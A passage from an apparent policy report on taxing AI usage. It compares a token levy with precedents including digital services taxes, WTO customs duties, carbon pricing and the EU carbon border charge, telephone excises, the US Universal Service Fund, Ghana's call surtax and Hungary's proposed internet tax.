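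The affiliate rule in H.R. 10044 would help only if the bank's group counted as an AI business. That would depend on whether a subsidiary that provides access to the rest of its group is selling that access. If not, the rule would apply to an AI company that sold through an affiliate but not to a customer that bought through one.

Wyden's proposal has a simpler solution for space data centres. If an operator claimed that its orbiting data centre was outside the United States, American customers would withhold the tax from their payments. At 2%, a customer with a $100 bill would send $98 to the operator and $2 to the government. Congress could extend this rule to data centres on foreign soil, whose treatment Wyden's staff have left open. A model company could still avoid this withholding by having a foreign affiliate rent the foreign chips and serve Americans, because no American would then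 pay the data centre directly.

Companies can also avoid a levy by importing work done with AI abroad. An American insurer might send its claims to a contractor in the Philippines that uses AI to process them. The insurer wouldn't be buying tokens itself, so a levy on American purchases of tokens wouldn't apply. If tokens made up a fifth of the contractor's costs, a 10% levy would leave an otherwise identical American competitor with costs 2% higher. Border charges on carbon are meant to solve the same problem for goods such as steel.

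### Retaliation against digital services taxes

Several European countries already tax digital companies based on where their users are. Digital services taxes generally take between 1.5% and 7.5% of revenue from sources such as online advertising and marketplaces, and apply only to companies with very large sales. Most of those companies are American, and the United States has threatened tariffs in response.

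US trade pressure led Canada to give up its digital services tax. The tax charged 3% on digital revenue from Canadian users, and the government expected it to raise C$7.2 billion over five years. In June 2025, just before the first payments were due, President Trump broke off trade talks over the tax. Within days, Canada announced that it would repeal the tax.

A foreign token tax would look much the same to Washington, because it would apply to sales, exempt small companies and fall mostly on American firms. The country that imposed it could also lose more from American tariffs than it gained in revenue. Suppose its customers buy $10 billion of AI services and it exports $50 billion of goods to the United States. A 3% levy on the services would raise $300 million, while a 5% American tariff on the goods would amount to $2.5 billion, more than eight times as much.

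Irwin and colleagues suggest that countries act together, and note that the European Union passed its data protection law and its AI Act despite American opposition. A large bloc is harder to threaten than Canada because American companies could not easily give up the bloc's customers. But those laws regulate conduct, and a tax paid mainly by American companies may provoke a stronger reaction.

Another option is to make sure existing value added taxes cover every digital service. Sean Bray of the Tax Foundation prefers this to a new excise on AI, according to Bloomberg Government. This approach is harder to criticize as discriminatory because domestic and foreign sellers pay the same rate and the tax does not single out AI. But because most businesses can deduct the tax, it could not achieve what Casar wants from a levy.

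A US levy would be much less likely to provoke retaliation, because American companies would pay most of it. It could still cause a dispute if, for instance, it taxed Chinese sellers more heavily than American ones.

### Customs duties on electronic transmissions

In 1998, members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) promised not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions, and regularly renewed the promise. In March 2026 they failed to agree on another extension, according to IISD's *A Turning Point for Digital Trade Policy* (2026). PwC's *WTO electronic transmissions moratorium expires* gives software downloads and cloud services as examples of what the promise covered, and access to an AI model over the internet seems to fit that description.

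Bloomberg Government's *WTO Talks End With No Deal to Extend E-Commerce Tariff Ban* (2026) attributes the deadlock to disagreement over how long to extend the ban. A draft text would have continued it for five years, with a review after four. According to the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, most members supported the draft, but Brazil and Turkey did not. The WTO's General Council reached no decision at its October meeting, and Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions* describes the ban as "currently lapsed".

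Many countries are still bound by other promises. Hogan Lovells, a law firm, notes that several bilateral and regional agreements prohibit such duties, and that the United States and 22 other members agreed in the spring to refrain from them at least until May. Digital Watch's *WTO Ministerial* reports that a group of countries is going ahead with a separate agreement on electronic commerce, concluded in 2024, that also bans them. In July the United States, Brazil, India and Pakistan questioned that agreement's status in the WTO, while Singapore and China defended the interim arrangements, according to Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026).

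The WTO ban on customs duties covered only charges on imports. It never stopped countries from charging value added tax on foreign digital services, and it would not have stopped a usage levy with the same rate for domestic and foreign sellers. Now that the ban has lapsed, a country without conflicting agreements may be able to tax foreign AI alone.

A country with no AI companies of its own would gain almost nothing from a customs duty on foreign AI services, since foreign sellers would already pay nearly all of a levy that applied equally to domestic and foreign sellers. A duty aimed openly at foreigners would also invite retaliation. It would be no easier to collect, because customs officers can't see tokens arrive and the government would need the same registered sellers and buyer declarations as for value added tax. Hogan Lovells expects the lapse of the World Trade Organization's ban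 on duties on electronic transmissions to have a muted immediate effect, partly because countries need time to create the legal machinery for such duties. The ban also lapsed from 1999 to 2001, after which members renewed it.

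## Carbon taxes as a precedent

Governments that tax carbon have already had to choose whom to charge, check what companies report and deal with production moving abroad. They had a large advantage, because burning a given amount of a fuel releases the same amount of carbon dioxide anywhere.

### A few thousand payers

*The Design of a Carbon Tax* (Metcalf and Weisbach, 2009) bases its plan for the United States on the fixed relation between the carbon in a fuel and the carbon dioxide released when it burns. This relation lets a government tax the fuel before anyone burns it, without measuring exhaust. The country had 146 working oil refineries and 247 million registered motor vehicles, so the plan would tax oil at the refineries. It would tax coal at the mines, of which there were 1,438. Natural gas came from almost 450,000 wells, but the 500 largest operators produced more than 93% of it.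 A tax with fewer than 3,000 collection points could cover 80% of American greenhouse gas emissions.

The next table applies a tax of $50 per tonne of carbon dioxide to their figures. Each row is for an amount of fuel containing a million British thermal units of energy.

| Fuel | Carbon dioxide | Tax |
|---|---|---|
| Coal | 93 to 104 kg | $4.65 to $5.20 |
| Crude oil | 74 kg | $3.70 |
| Natural gas | 54 kg | $2.70 |

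A factory that switches from coal to gas and uses the same amount of energy cuts its carbon tax and its emissions by the same proportion, 42% to 48%.

The main exception is fuel that nobody burns, such as the oil in asphalt. Metcalf and Weisbach would give a credit for it. They would also exempt exchanges of stock between refineries, to avoid taxing the same oil twice. Real schemes often charge further down the supply chain. The EU's carbon market, in which companies need a permit for each tonne they emit, applies mainly to power stations and factories.

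### Does AI have a refinery?

A tax on the most advanced AI chips could be collected from the few companies that design and make them. But a chip is more like an engine than a fuel, so a tax on its sale, like a flat fee per registered chip, would not grow with use.

Like refineries, model companies are few, and they already count tokens. However, drivers have to keep buying petrol, while a company that downloads an open-weight model once can generate tokens for as long as it has chips and power. A tax on model companies would miss those tokens. Large data centres are the closest equivalent to refineries, because every new answer needs more chip time and electricity. A tax on data centres would still miss small private servers, and it would also cover computing unrelated to AI.

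A carbon tax also relies on the fact that a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage to the climate wherever it comes from, because it mixes into the whole atmosphere. Other environmental harms are less uniform. Faivre and Cen give the example of a gallon of water, which matters more in a dry region than in a wet one. The harm from a million tokens varies far more, and even with a perfect collection point, a tax office could not use a table of conversion factors to work out how much harm a particular million will do.

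### What carbon prices have achieved

*Systematic review and meta-analysis of ex-post evaluations* (Döbbeling-Hildebrandt, Miersch and colleagues, 2024) is the best summary of the evidence on how carbon prices affect emissions. The review used machine learning to help screen 16,748 studies and found 80 that compared emissions under a carbon price with an estimate of what they would have been without one. These studies cover 21 schemes, including taxes and permit markets. In 17 schemes, emissions fell by a statistically significant 5% to 21%. Researchers and journals are more likely to publish striking results, and correcting for this lowers the range to between 4% and 15% and the average reduction from 10.4% to 6.8%.

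Almost half of the studies had a medium or high risk of bias, and some of the largest effects probably had other causes. A permit market for power stations in the north-eastern United States was associated with a 21% cut in emissions at an average price of only $3 per tonne, but it started around the same time as the shale boom, which made gas much cheaper.

Higher carbon prices were not associated with larger emissions cuts across countries. China's pilot markets cut emissions by 13.1% with average prices below $8, while the EU's market cut them by 7.3% at $20. The most likely explanation is that China had more cheap ways to pollute less. Within one country, a higher price should still cut emissions more. In earlier research, fuel consumption fell by 0.31% to 0.85% in the long run for each 1% rise in price. If AI customers reacted as fuel buyers do, a 10% levy passed on in full would cut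 use by roughly 3% to 8.5%.

Sweden has one of the oldest and highest carbon taxes. It began in 1991 at 250 kronor per tonne and reached 1,330 kronor by 2023. For much of that time, industry paid a lower rate to protect it from foreign competitors. The tax covers about 40% of Swedish emissions, mainly from transport and buildings. Döbbeling-Hildebrandt and colleagues cite evidence that raising the tax reduced emissions further.

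All these studies measure emissions, which for carbon is nearly the same as measuring the harm. If researchers found that a usage levy had cut token use by 7%, they still wouldn't know how much fraud or hacking had fallen, if at all.

### Twenty years of emissions records

A company in the EU's carbon market generally calculates its emissions from the fuel and materials it uses, following a plan approved by a regulator. An independent verifier then checks its annual emissions report.

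This system took years to build. When the market opened in 2005, governments had few reliable figures for individual plants and relied heavily on estimates when they handed out permits. The first verified reports, published in spring 2006, showed that companies had emitted less than their permits allowed, and the price of a permit roughly halved within weeks. The EU did not replace its early monitoring guidelines with directly binding regulations until 2013.

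The records were useful for more than collecting the charge. Governments learned from them that they had issued too many permits, and researchers have used data on individual plants to work out whether the market reduces emissions. Governments can collect such records without a charge. The United States, which has no federal carbon tax, began requiring large facilities to track their emissions in 2010.

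### The EU's charge on imports

A carbon price in one country can push production and its emissions to another. The EU long tried to prevent this leakage by giving its factories free permits. It is now replacing them with a charge on imports, the carbon border adjustment mechanism (CBAM), which took effect in January 2026. According to Reuters' *EU agrees to expand and strengthen carbon emissions border levy* (2026), the charge covers steel, cement, aluminium, fertilisers, electricity and hydrogen. Importers must buy certificates. Mondaq's *European Commission issues CBAM operational rules and proposes downstream extension* explains that from 2027 the price of these certificates will follow the weekly average in the EU's carbon market.

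Customs officers can calculate value added tax on an import from its price. A carbon charge is harder to calculate, because two identical steel beams can come from mills with very different emissions. Metcalf and Weisbach suggested taxing imports at an average rate and letting any firm prove that its own emissions were lower. The EU's system similarly lets importers declare a plant's actual emissions, checked by an accredited verifier, or use official default values for each product and country of origin.

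These default values resemble the norm rates that Irwin and colleagues propose for tokens, but the EU deliberately sets them high by adding a mark-up. EUROMETAL's *Draft CBAM default values act clarifies revision logic* gives the mark-up as 10% in 2026, 20% in 2027 and 30% in 2028. Europalov's *EUs karbongrensejusteringsmekanisme* (2025), a Norwegian page that reproduces the regulation's preamble, explains that the EU adds the mark-up because some plants emit more than their country's average, and importers of their goods should not gain by using that average.

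If three steel mills emit 1, 2 and 3 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel, and the default for mills that don't prove their emissions is the average, 2, only the cleanest mill would prove its real figure. The other two would be taxed as if they emitted 2 tonnes when they actually average 2.5, so the government would collect too little. With a default of 3, the two cleaner mills would both have a reason to prove their emissions. Similarly, the EU assigns materials of unknown origin the value of the country with the highest emissions, so that nobody can save money by claiming not to know where something came from.

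Verifying emissions costs money, however, which matters most to small exporters. Suppose a mill emits 1.8 tonnes of CO2 per tonne of steel, the default before the mark-up is 2 tonnes, and a certificate for one tonne of CO2 costs €80. With the mark-up, the default is 2.2 tonnes in 2026, so using verified figures saves €32 per tonne of steel. If verification costs €16,000 a year, it pays off above 500 tonnes of annual exports. In 2028 the default rises to 2.6 tonnes, which doubles the saving and lowers the threshold to 250 tonnes. These numbers are invented. *A guide to the EU CBAM* (Neder, 2026) puts the real threshold for Chinese flat steel at 550 tonnes in 2026 and 350 in 2034.

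A tax office could set high norm rates for tokens in the same way and let companies prove that they used fewer. But a verifier can visit a steel mill and check its fuel purchases, while most methods for auditing tokens are still experimental. Norm rates would also go out of date much faster. The EU has until December 2027 to revise its default values, whereas OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Sol after a week. Even for steel and cement, the EU's tables contained mistakes. Europalov's *EUs karbongrensejusteringsmekanisme* (2026) reproduces a correction from July that restored values accidentally left out for countries such as Albania and Zambia. Until then, importers of goods from those countries had faced general default values that were at least as high.

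#### Reporting before paying

From October 2023 until the end of 2025, importers had to report emissions but paid nothing. The reports showed that a small share of importers accounted for nearly all the emissions, so the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2025/2083* (2025) simplified the rules by exempting companies that import less than 50 tonnes a year of most of the covered goods. Despite the long preparation, verifiers could get access to the official registry only from 1 September 2026, eight months after the charge began, according to The Brussels Times' *EU prepares for stricter carbon checks on imports with new guidance* (2026).

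#### Ways around the border charge

Exporters can reduce the charge without reducing emissions by sending their cleanest goods to Europe and selling the rest elsewhere. Neder estimates that Chinese exporters would owe €1,385 million a year in 2034 if their goods had average emissions for China, but only €303 million if they reserved their cleanest products for the EU. This is feasible because the covered exports are 0.8% of China's flat steel production. If a country taxed the carbon emitted in producing each answer, an AI company could do the same even more easily by sending that country's requests to its cleanest data centres.

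Companies can also avoid the charge by importing finished products made from the taxed material. On 1 December 2026, EU governments and the European Parliament provisionally agreed to add 417 such products to the EU's carbon border levy (CBAM) from January 2028, as Silva (2026) reports in *European Council, Parliament provisionally agree CBAM downstream extension*. The equivalent for AI would be a charge on the tokens used to process an insurance claim abroad. Officials would have to find out how much AI a foreign contractor had used, without a production site to inspect as there is for steel.

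### Canada's rebate

In 2019 Canada introduced a federal carbon charge on consumers' fuel in provinces without an adequate carbon price of their own. It rose from C$20 per tonne to C$80 in 2024, or about 17.6 cents per litre of petrol. The government returned roughly 90% of the money to households. The payments did not depend on how much fuel a household used, so households still had an incentive to use less. In 2024–25 a family of four in Ontario received C$1,120. If it used 2,000 litres of petrol and 2,000 cubic metres of natural gas, it paid about C$660 in direct charges and came out about C$460 ahead, before counting higher prices for other goods.

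The rebate therefore protected most families' budgets fairly well, and the charge survived two national elections. But drivers were reminded of the charge whenever they bought petrol, while the rebate later arrived as a quarterly bank deposit, sometimes with a label that recipients did not recognise. Ontario ordered petrol stations to display stickers about the cost, until a court struck down the rule. In 2023 the federal government suspended the charge on heating oil, which many households in the Atlantic provinces use, and people who heated with gas asked why they still had to pay.

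Canada's opposition promised to "axe the tax". In March 2025 Mark Carney, the new prime minister, whose party had introduced the consumer carbon charge, cut it to zero from 1 April. British Columbia ended its own consumer carbon tax on the same day, after almost 17 years. Canada kept its carbon price for industry, which most voters never saw on a bill. Australia had also compensated households for its carbon tax, by cutting income taxes, but a new government repealed the carbon tax in 2014, after two years.

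A usage levy might attract less opposition because businesses would pay most of it, but it would also raise little money to return to voters. If the United States divided the $3.9 billion from a 3% levy among about 130 million households, each would receive about $30 a year.

### Which lessons carry over to AI

Much of the administration of a carbon tax would also work for a tax on AI. A government could collect from a few large companies, require reports for a year or two before charging anything, and set high default values that companies could challenge. It could also copy the rule on exchanges between refineries, so that a 3% levy did not compound when one AI company sold to another. Metcalf and Weisbach want an expert agency to adjust the rate as evidence about the harm changes. Such an agency would be even more useful for a specific token tax, because the price of tokens can halve in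 a year.

The carbon precedent fails where it depends on every unit doing the same harm. Metcalf and Weisbach would extend the tax to smaller sources until the cost of collecting from one more exceeded the benefit. Exempting the small operators that produce less than 7% of American gas would miss less than 7% of the emissions from that gas. But the users behind 7% of all tokens could be responsible for almost all the serious misuse of AI, or for none of it. An exemption that loses very little revenue could therefore leave out the users who matter most for safety.

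A government that taxes carbon doesn't need to decide who should cut emissions. A tonne saved by a steel mill helps the climate as much as a tonne saved by a driver, so the government can leave the cuts to whoever can make them most cheaply. With AI, it matters a great deal whether a tax reduces use by a student or by someone planning an attack. The precedent applies fully only to the carbon emissions from AI's electricity, and a tax on the fuel that power stations burn would cover those without counting tokens.

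## Telephone and internet levies as a precedent

Phone calls have changed far more since 1990 than petrol, which still contains the same amount of carbon per litre. Companies have found new ways to carry calls, price them and bundle them with other services, and governments that taxed calls, and later data, often failed to keep up.

### A tax that depended on how carriers billed

The United States first taxed telephone service in 1898, and by 2006 the rate was 3% of the bill, according to the IRS (2006). The tax covered local and long-distance calls. The Congressional Research Service's *CRS Analyzes Telephone Excise Tax* quotes the legal definition of a long-distance call, which required the charge to vary with "the distance and elapsed transmission time" of each call. Congress wrote that definition in 1965, when a ten-minute call from New York to Los Angeles cost much more than one to Boston.

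Distance later came to have little effect on carriers' costs, and the carriers simplified their prices. In 1995 Sprint began advertising evening and weekend calls to anywhere in the country for 10 cents a minute. By 2006 carriers billed the vast majority of long-distance calls by duration alone, according to Ryan's *IRS Acquiesces on Application of Federal Excise Tax to Long-Distance Charges*, a note from a tax consultancy.

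The IRS kept collecting the 3% tax, interpreting the definition to cover charges based on either distance or time. Large customers, including the railway company Amtrak and the insurer Fortis, sued for refunds, and five federal appeals courts agreed with them that the definition required both. In May 2006 the IRS announced that it would stop fighting these cases. Treasury Secretary John Snow said it was time to end the tax permanently.

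The government also had to return the tax on long-distance service billed after February 2003. Since few people had kept their old phone bills, it offered individuals a standard refund of $30 to $60, depending on household size, according to the Los Angeles Times' *IRS Sets Up Phone-Tax Refund*. Ignoring interest, a $30 refund equals the 3% tax on $1,000 of long-distance calls, or about $24 of calls a month over the 41 months covered.

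The tax on local service survived, but customers could avoid that too by buying bundled service. The IRS's *Communications Excise Tax; Toll Telephone Service* (2007) treats local and long-distance service as untaxed when they are sold together without a separate price for the local part. A customer who paid $25 for local service alone owed 75 cents in tax, but would have owed nothing for the same service in a $50 package.

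A token tax could fail in the same way if legislators defined it by how AI companies bill today. If a statute taxed AI services whose price "varies with the number of input and output tokens", a seller that charged only for output could use the argument that won Amtrak its refund and claim that it owed nothing. Subscriptions and charges per completed task would fall outside the definition. Sellers might make these changes for commercial reasons, as the phone companies did, and discover the tax saving afterwards.

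H.R. 10044 mostly avoids this mistake because its tax does not depend on how AI companies bill. Its vague definition of tokens will cause disputes, but it would also cover a future model that reads raw bytes instead of chunks of text, as today's models do. A precise technical definition would be easier to apply in 2027 but more likely to be out of date in 2035.

The safest law would tax the service the customer receives, whatever the unit of billing, and let the Treasury update the technical definitions. Congress would have to grant that power explicitly. Since 2024, American courts no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute, so the Treasury would be even less likely than the IRS was to persuade a court to read an outdated definition broadly.

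### When the rate rises because the base shrinks

Phone companies in the United States also pay into the Universal Service Fund, which spends about $8 billion a year subsidising phone and internet service for rural areas, people on low incomes, schools, libraries and rural clinics. Congress set up the modern system in 1996. The excise has a fixed rate, but the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) recalculates the rate for the fund every quarter. It works out how much the fund needs and divides that amount among carriers in proportion to their revenue from interstate and international calls. The resulting percentage of revenue is called the contribution factor.

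If *C* is the amount the fund needs and *R* is the revenue that carriers expect to collect, then

contribution factor = *C* / (0.99 × (*R* − *C*)).

The FCC subtracts *C* from *R* because carriers usually recover their contributions from customers, so *R* includes money that is itself a contribution. The 0.99 allows for 1% of contributions going unpaid. The FCC's *Proposed Third Quarter 2026 Universal Service Contribution Factor* (2026) gives the figures for one quarter:

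1. The programmes needed $2,086 million and their administration $66 million. Corrections for earlier quarters reduced the total by $149 million, which left *C* at $2,003 million.
2. Carriers expected revenue of $7,222 million. Subtracting *C* and then 1% left $5,167 million.
3. Dividing $2,003 million by $5,167 million gives 38.77%, which the FCC rounded up to 38.8%.

The factor was originally 3%, according to *A Floppy-Disk Fund for a Broadband World* (Westling, 2026), an opinion piece that calls on Congress to replace the system. The next table shows how the factor has changed recently.

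| Quarter | Contribution factor |
|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2016 | 17.9% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 37.0% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 38.8% |
| Fourth quarter of 2026 | 42.0% |
| First quarter of 2027 | 48.3% |

Neenan (2026) points out in *USF Contribution Factor to Hit Record 48.3% in First Quarter of 2027* that the last figure is a record for the third quarter in a row.

The contribution factor has risen mainly because the revenue it applies to has shrunk. The Congressional Research Service's *The Universal Service Fund Contribution Base* (2026) finds that carriers reported less and less revenue from voice calls from 2016 to 2025, while the fund's annual payments stayed fairly stable. *Federal Universal Service Support Mechanisms Quarterly Contribution Base* (2026), from the fund's administrator, the Universal Service Administrative Company (USAC), puts carriers' expected revenue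 for the fourth quarter of 2026 at $6.91 billion, 4.3% less than in the previous quarter. Even if the fund's needs had not changed, the formula would have raised the factor to 41.2%, which accounts for about three quarters of the increase to 42.0%.

The formula also makes the factor rise faster as revenue falls. If carriers' revenue fell to half its third-quarter level and *C* stayed the same, the factor would more than triple, to 126%.

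The decline comes partly from customers replacing phone calls with messages and video calls, and partly from accounting. INCOMPAS's *USForward Report* (2021), an industry-commissioned study, found that companies selling voice and broadband together attribute only a small part of the price to voice, which is the part the fund can charge. This saves more money when the factor is higher. Attributing $5 less of a monthly bill to interstate calls saved 15 cents when the factor was 3% and saves $2.10 at 42%.

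The FCC has already widened the base once, in 2006, when it required companies that carry calls over the internet to contribute. A court upheld the decision the following year. Broadband itself remains outside the base. An INCOMPAS study that favours including it estimated that doing so would bring the factor below 4%. Westling objects that a charge on broadband would make internet access more expensive for the people the fund is supposed to help, and that households earning $20,000 and $2 million would pay the same surcharge for the same service.

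#### What this means for a fee with a fixed total

The fund shows a weakness in fees that must raise a fixed total, like those on tobacco companies. When the industry shrinks, the rate on the remaining sales has to rise. This hardly matters for a small fee. A $100 million charge on OpenAI and Anthropic would still be under 0.8% of their sales if those sales fell by 90%.

A government that relied on an AI levy to replace a fixed amount of payroll tax would be in a much worse position. To raise $50 billion a year, less than 3% of today's payroll tax, it would have to charge 38% of the two companies' present sales. At that rate, many customers would find it worthwhile to host an open-weight model themselves. The government would then have to raise the rate on the remaining sales to collect the same amount, which would encourage more customers to leave.

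The rapid growth of AI sales does not rule out the same spiral, since long-distance revenue was also growing in 1996. A fixed percentage prevents the spiral because a fall in sales reduces the government's receipts instead of raising the rate on the remaining sales, but the government then has to cover the shortfall from another source.

One of the fund's smaller rules would be worth copying. Carriers pay each quarter based on their own revenue forecasts, which USAC later compares with their actual annual revenue. A carrier that forecast too little pays the difference at the average of the year's two highest factors, while one that forecast too much gets a refund at the average of the two lowest. The factor for the first quarter of 2026 was 37.6%, according to TLP's *FCC Announces Proposed USF Q1 Contribution Factor* (2025), and the averages for 2026 are 40.4% for underpayments and 37.3%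 for refunds. Guessing wrong in either direction costs the carrier money, and no official has to prove that it did so on purpose. The same rule could apply to an AI company that paid a levy in instalments based on forecast usage.

#### The fund in court

Consumers' Research, a nonprofit group, argued that the arrangement was unconstitutional because Congress had let an agency raise money without setting a rate or a maximum. In June 2025 the Supreme Court rejected that argument by six votes to three in *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers’ Research* (2025). The law requires the FCC to collect contributions "sufficient" to support universal service, which the Court read to mean neither less nor more than its programmes need. The Court also found that the FCC makes the decisions itself and takes only non-binding advice from USAC.

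Congress could therefore probably let an agency adjust the rate of an AI levy if the law made clear how much money the agency should raise and for what. A law directing an agency to set whatever rate it thought best for society would be riskier.

The same group won a narrower case in October 2026. In *Consumers' Research v. Federal Communications Commission*, Clement (2026) wrote for the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, that the FCC had no authority to create USAC because Congress had never specifically authorised it. The court cancelled the contribution factor for the fourth quarter of 2025, which was 38.1%. *Fifth Circuit Rules the FCC Lacked Authority to Create USAC* (Lide and Stokes, 2026) explains that the ruling directly affects only that factor, but its reasoning threatens USAC, which has run the fund for almost thirty years. Consumer groups plan to challenge the decision. If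 Congress wanted a joint registry outside the tax office to collect AI companies' usage reports, it would be wise to name the registry in the law that creates it.

#### Asking AI companies to pay for broadband

Some people want to rescue the fund with money from AI. *USF Reform Could Put Hyperscalers, Data Centers on the Hook* (Keith, 2026) reports that former FCC officials and broadband advocates see large cloud companies and other heavy network users as possible contributors. NTCA, which represents rural carriers, lists cloud computing among the "obvious and compelling" sources, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rural Telcos Urge Focus on Operational Expenses for Universal Service*. Two bills in Congress, S. 1651 and H.R. 4032, would require contributions from broadband companies and "edge providers", which offer content, applications or services over the internet. A congressional working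 group was still preparing its own draft in October, according to *USF Working Group ‘Getting Closer and Closer’ to Discussion Draft* (Neenan, 2026).

Charging AI companies could lower the factor substantially. OpenAI and Anthropic together took in $26.95 billion in the third quarter, almost four times the revenue that carriers expect from taxable calls in the fourth. If the fund could charge all of those sales, the factor would fall from 42% to roughly 6%, and the two companies would cover about four fifths of the cost. In practice, the factor would fall less with these two companies alone, because the fund could not easily charge their foreign sales, but it would fall further if the fund also charged the big cloud companies.

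Edge providers reply that they already invest heavily in networks and that their revenue may not be stable enough to support the fund. Telecompetitor's *Assessing USF Fees to Cloud Providers Could Cost Billions in GDP* describes an industry report's warning that fees on cloud companies could cost the economy billions, and a critic's answer that these companies had flourished partly because of infrastructure the fund supports. Both may be right, but neither argument has much to do with safety or lost jobs, and the money would go to rural networks and phone discounts. An AI company could pay this charge on top of a usage levy.

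### Ghana's meter on incoming calls

Fifteen African countries put a surtax on calls from abroad between about 2009 and 2014, according to GSMA's *Surtaxes on International Incoming Traffic in Africa* (2014). The GSMA, the trade body of mobile operators, opposed the surtax. Governments set a price per minute that local operators had to charge foreign operators for completing a call, and kept part of it. The idea must have been attractive because the callers were mostly abroad and could not vote.

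Ghana's 2009 law set the price of incoming calls at 19 US cents a minute, and the government took 6 cents of that. GSMA (2012) reports that this was a 58% increase, so the earlier price was about 12 cents. One operator's revenue from incoming calls fell by 12% in the first six months. If the operator counted only the 13 cents a minute it kept, it handled about 19% fewer minutes. If it counted the full 19 cents, the drop was about 44%. According to the GSMA, the OECD, which has less of a stake in the matter, also found that higher charges on incoming calls reduced demand and that revenue did not rise in proportion.

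Many of the missing minutes still reached Ghana through SIM boxes, devices that hold dozens of local SIM cards. The owner of a SIM box brings a foreign call into the country over the internet, and the box redials it as a local call, which owes no surtax. Suppose a local call costs 4 cents a minute. Before the surtax, when the official rate was 12 cents, the owner could undercut it and keep up to 8 cents a minute. After the surtax, when the official rate was 19 cents, the owner could keep up to 15 cents, nearly twice as much.

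A usage levy with an exemption for businesses would create a similar opportunity for evasion. A reseller could register as a business, buy tokens free of tax and sell them to consumers through a website unknown to the tax office. With a 10% levy, the reseller would save 10 cents for every dollar of tokens, which may not be worth the risk. At Cuban's 50-cent ceiling, the saving on GPT-6 Luna would be more than six times the price of the tokens, a much stronger incentive than SIM box owners ever had in Ghana.

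#### From counting minutes to watching the network

Governments did not want to rely on operators' own counts, so they installed systems that measured traffic in real time. A private contractor typically ran the equipment and received a share of the surtax, which gave it an interest in finding more taxable minutes. GSMA's *Traffic Monitoring* (2022) says that such systems can collect, record or tap into the content of communications. Officials justified the systems as a way to verify tax payments, see how much traffic the networks carried, and catch SIM boxes, which the surtax had made more profitable.

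Some countries later extended these systems to text messages, domestic calls, mobile data and mobile money transactions. In Ghana, two citizens sued in 2018 over a new monitoring platform run by a contractor called Kelni GVG, fearing that the state could use it to listen to calls. The government said the platform could not do that. In March 2020, at the start of the pandemic, the president ordered phone companies to supply subscribers' details and location data through the regulator's platform. The government said this was for contact tracing. A lawyer, Francis Kwarteng Arthur, challenged the order in court, and in 2021 a judge in Accra ruled that it violated his right to privacy and ordered the data deleted.

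A tax official who wanted an independent token count might ask for the same kind of equipment at the entrance to every large data centre. If that equipment had access to prompts, it could reveal medical worries, legal strategies and unpublished research, whereas a phone meter that records only numbers and durations reveals who talks to whom.

The secure hardware described earlier would be a better choice, because it could count tokens for the tax office without revealing the text. Legislators should also specify what officials may use the figures for, because equipment that can do more than its original job tends to be put to other uses. If a government wants to monitor dangerous uses of AI, it can propose that openly instead of building the means into a tax.

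### Charging by the bit and the gigabyte

The closest precedent for the token tax is the bit tax proposed in the 1990s. The Canadian economist Arthur Cordell, writing with Ran Ide, argued that computer networks were creating wealth while displacing workers, and that governments should tax the bits those networks carried to replace the lost tax revenue. An expert group led by the economist Luc Soete urged the European Commission to study the idea, but the Commission rejected it in 1997. The Tax Foundation now cites the bit tax as a warning to anyone designing a token tax.

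In 1999 the United Nations Development Programme suggested a tax rate at which someone who sent 100 emails a day, each with a 10-kilobyte document, would pay 1 cent. Those emails total 1 megabyte, so the rate was 1 cent per megabyte. An hour of high-definition video takes about 3,000 megabytes, so it would cost $30 in tax today at that rate.

The bit tax also treated all bits alike, so a cartoon would be taxed far more than a short message that closes a million-dollar sale. Tokens are a somewhat better measure, since each one costs the seller money to generate, but a fixed tax per token, like one per bit, could become prohibitive as prices fall.

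The United States chose to keep the internet largely free of special taxes. The Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 barred states and cities from newly taxing internet access, at first for three years. It also banned discriminatory taxes on electronic commerce, and that ban is the model for ALEC's proposed ban on AI taxes. Congress kept extending the law and made it permanent in 2016. Ron Wyden, one of the law's two main sponsors, now wants to tax data centres.

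The act does not stop Congress from taxing AI, but it could make it harder for a state to do so. Businesses have used it to challenge Maryland's tax on digital advertising, arguing that the state does not tax billboards or newspaper advertisements in the same way. An AI company could make a similar argument against a token tax like the one Steyer proposed for California. A court would then have the difficult task of deciding what the offline equivalent of a chatbot's answer is.

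#### Hungary, October 2014

On 21 October 2014, the Hungarian government proposed a tax of 150 forints, then about 60 US cents, on every gigabyte of internet traffic. It already taxed phone calls and text messages, and it proposed the new tax because people were replacing both with online services. Internet providers would have owed the tax, but most customers expected to end up paying it.

Hungary's proposed rate of $0.60 per gigabyte was about a seventeenth of what the United Nations agency had suggested, but it was still far too high for ordinary use. A household that used 50 gigabytes a month would have owed 7,500 forints, more than many families paid for their connection. After an outcry, the governing party offered to cap the tax at 700 forints a month for individuals and 5,000 for businesses. Tens of thousands of people marched in Budapest anyway, and on 31 October Prime Minister Viktor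 Orbán withdrew the plan.

The protesters were also angry about corruption and the government's treatment of the press, and many saw the tax as an attempt to restrict access to information. A charge on each question a student asks a chatbot might provoke similar protests, but a percentage tax on companies' AI bills probably would not.

The proposed cap would have turned the tax into a flat monthly charge for most households. At 150 forints per gigabyte, an individual would have reached the 700-forint limit after less than 5 gigabytes, or about an hour and a half of high-definition video, and any further use would have been untaxed. A similar cap for each subscriber would probably make a token tax more popular, but the tax would no longer discourage the heaviest users.
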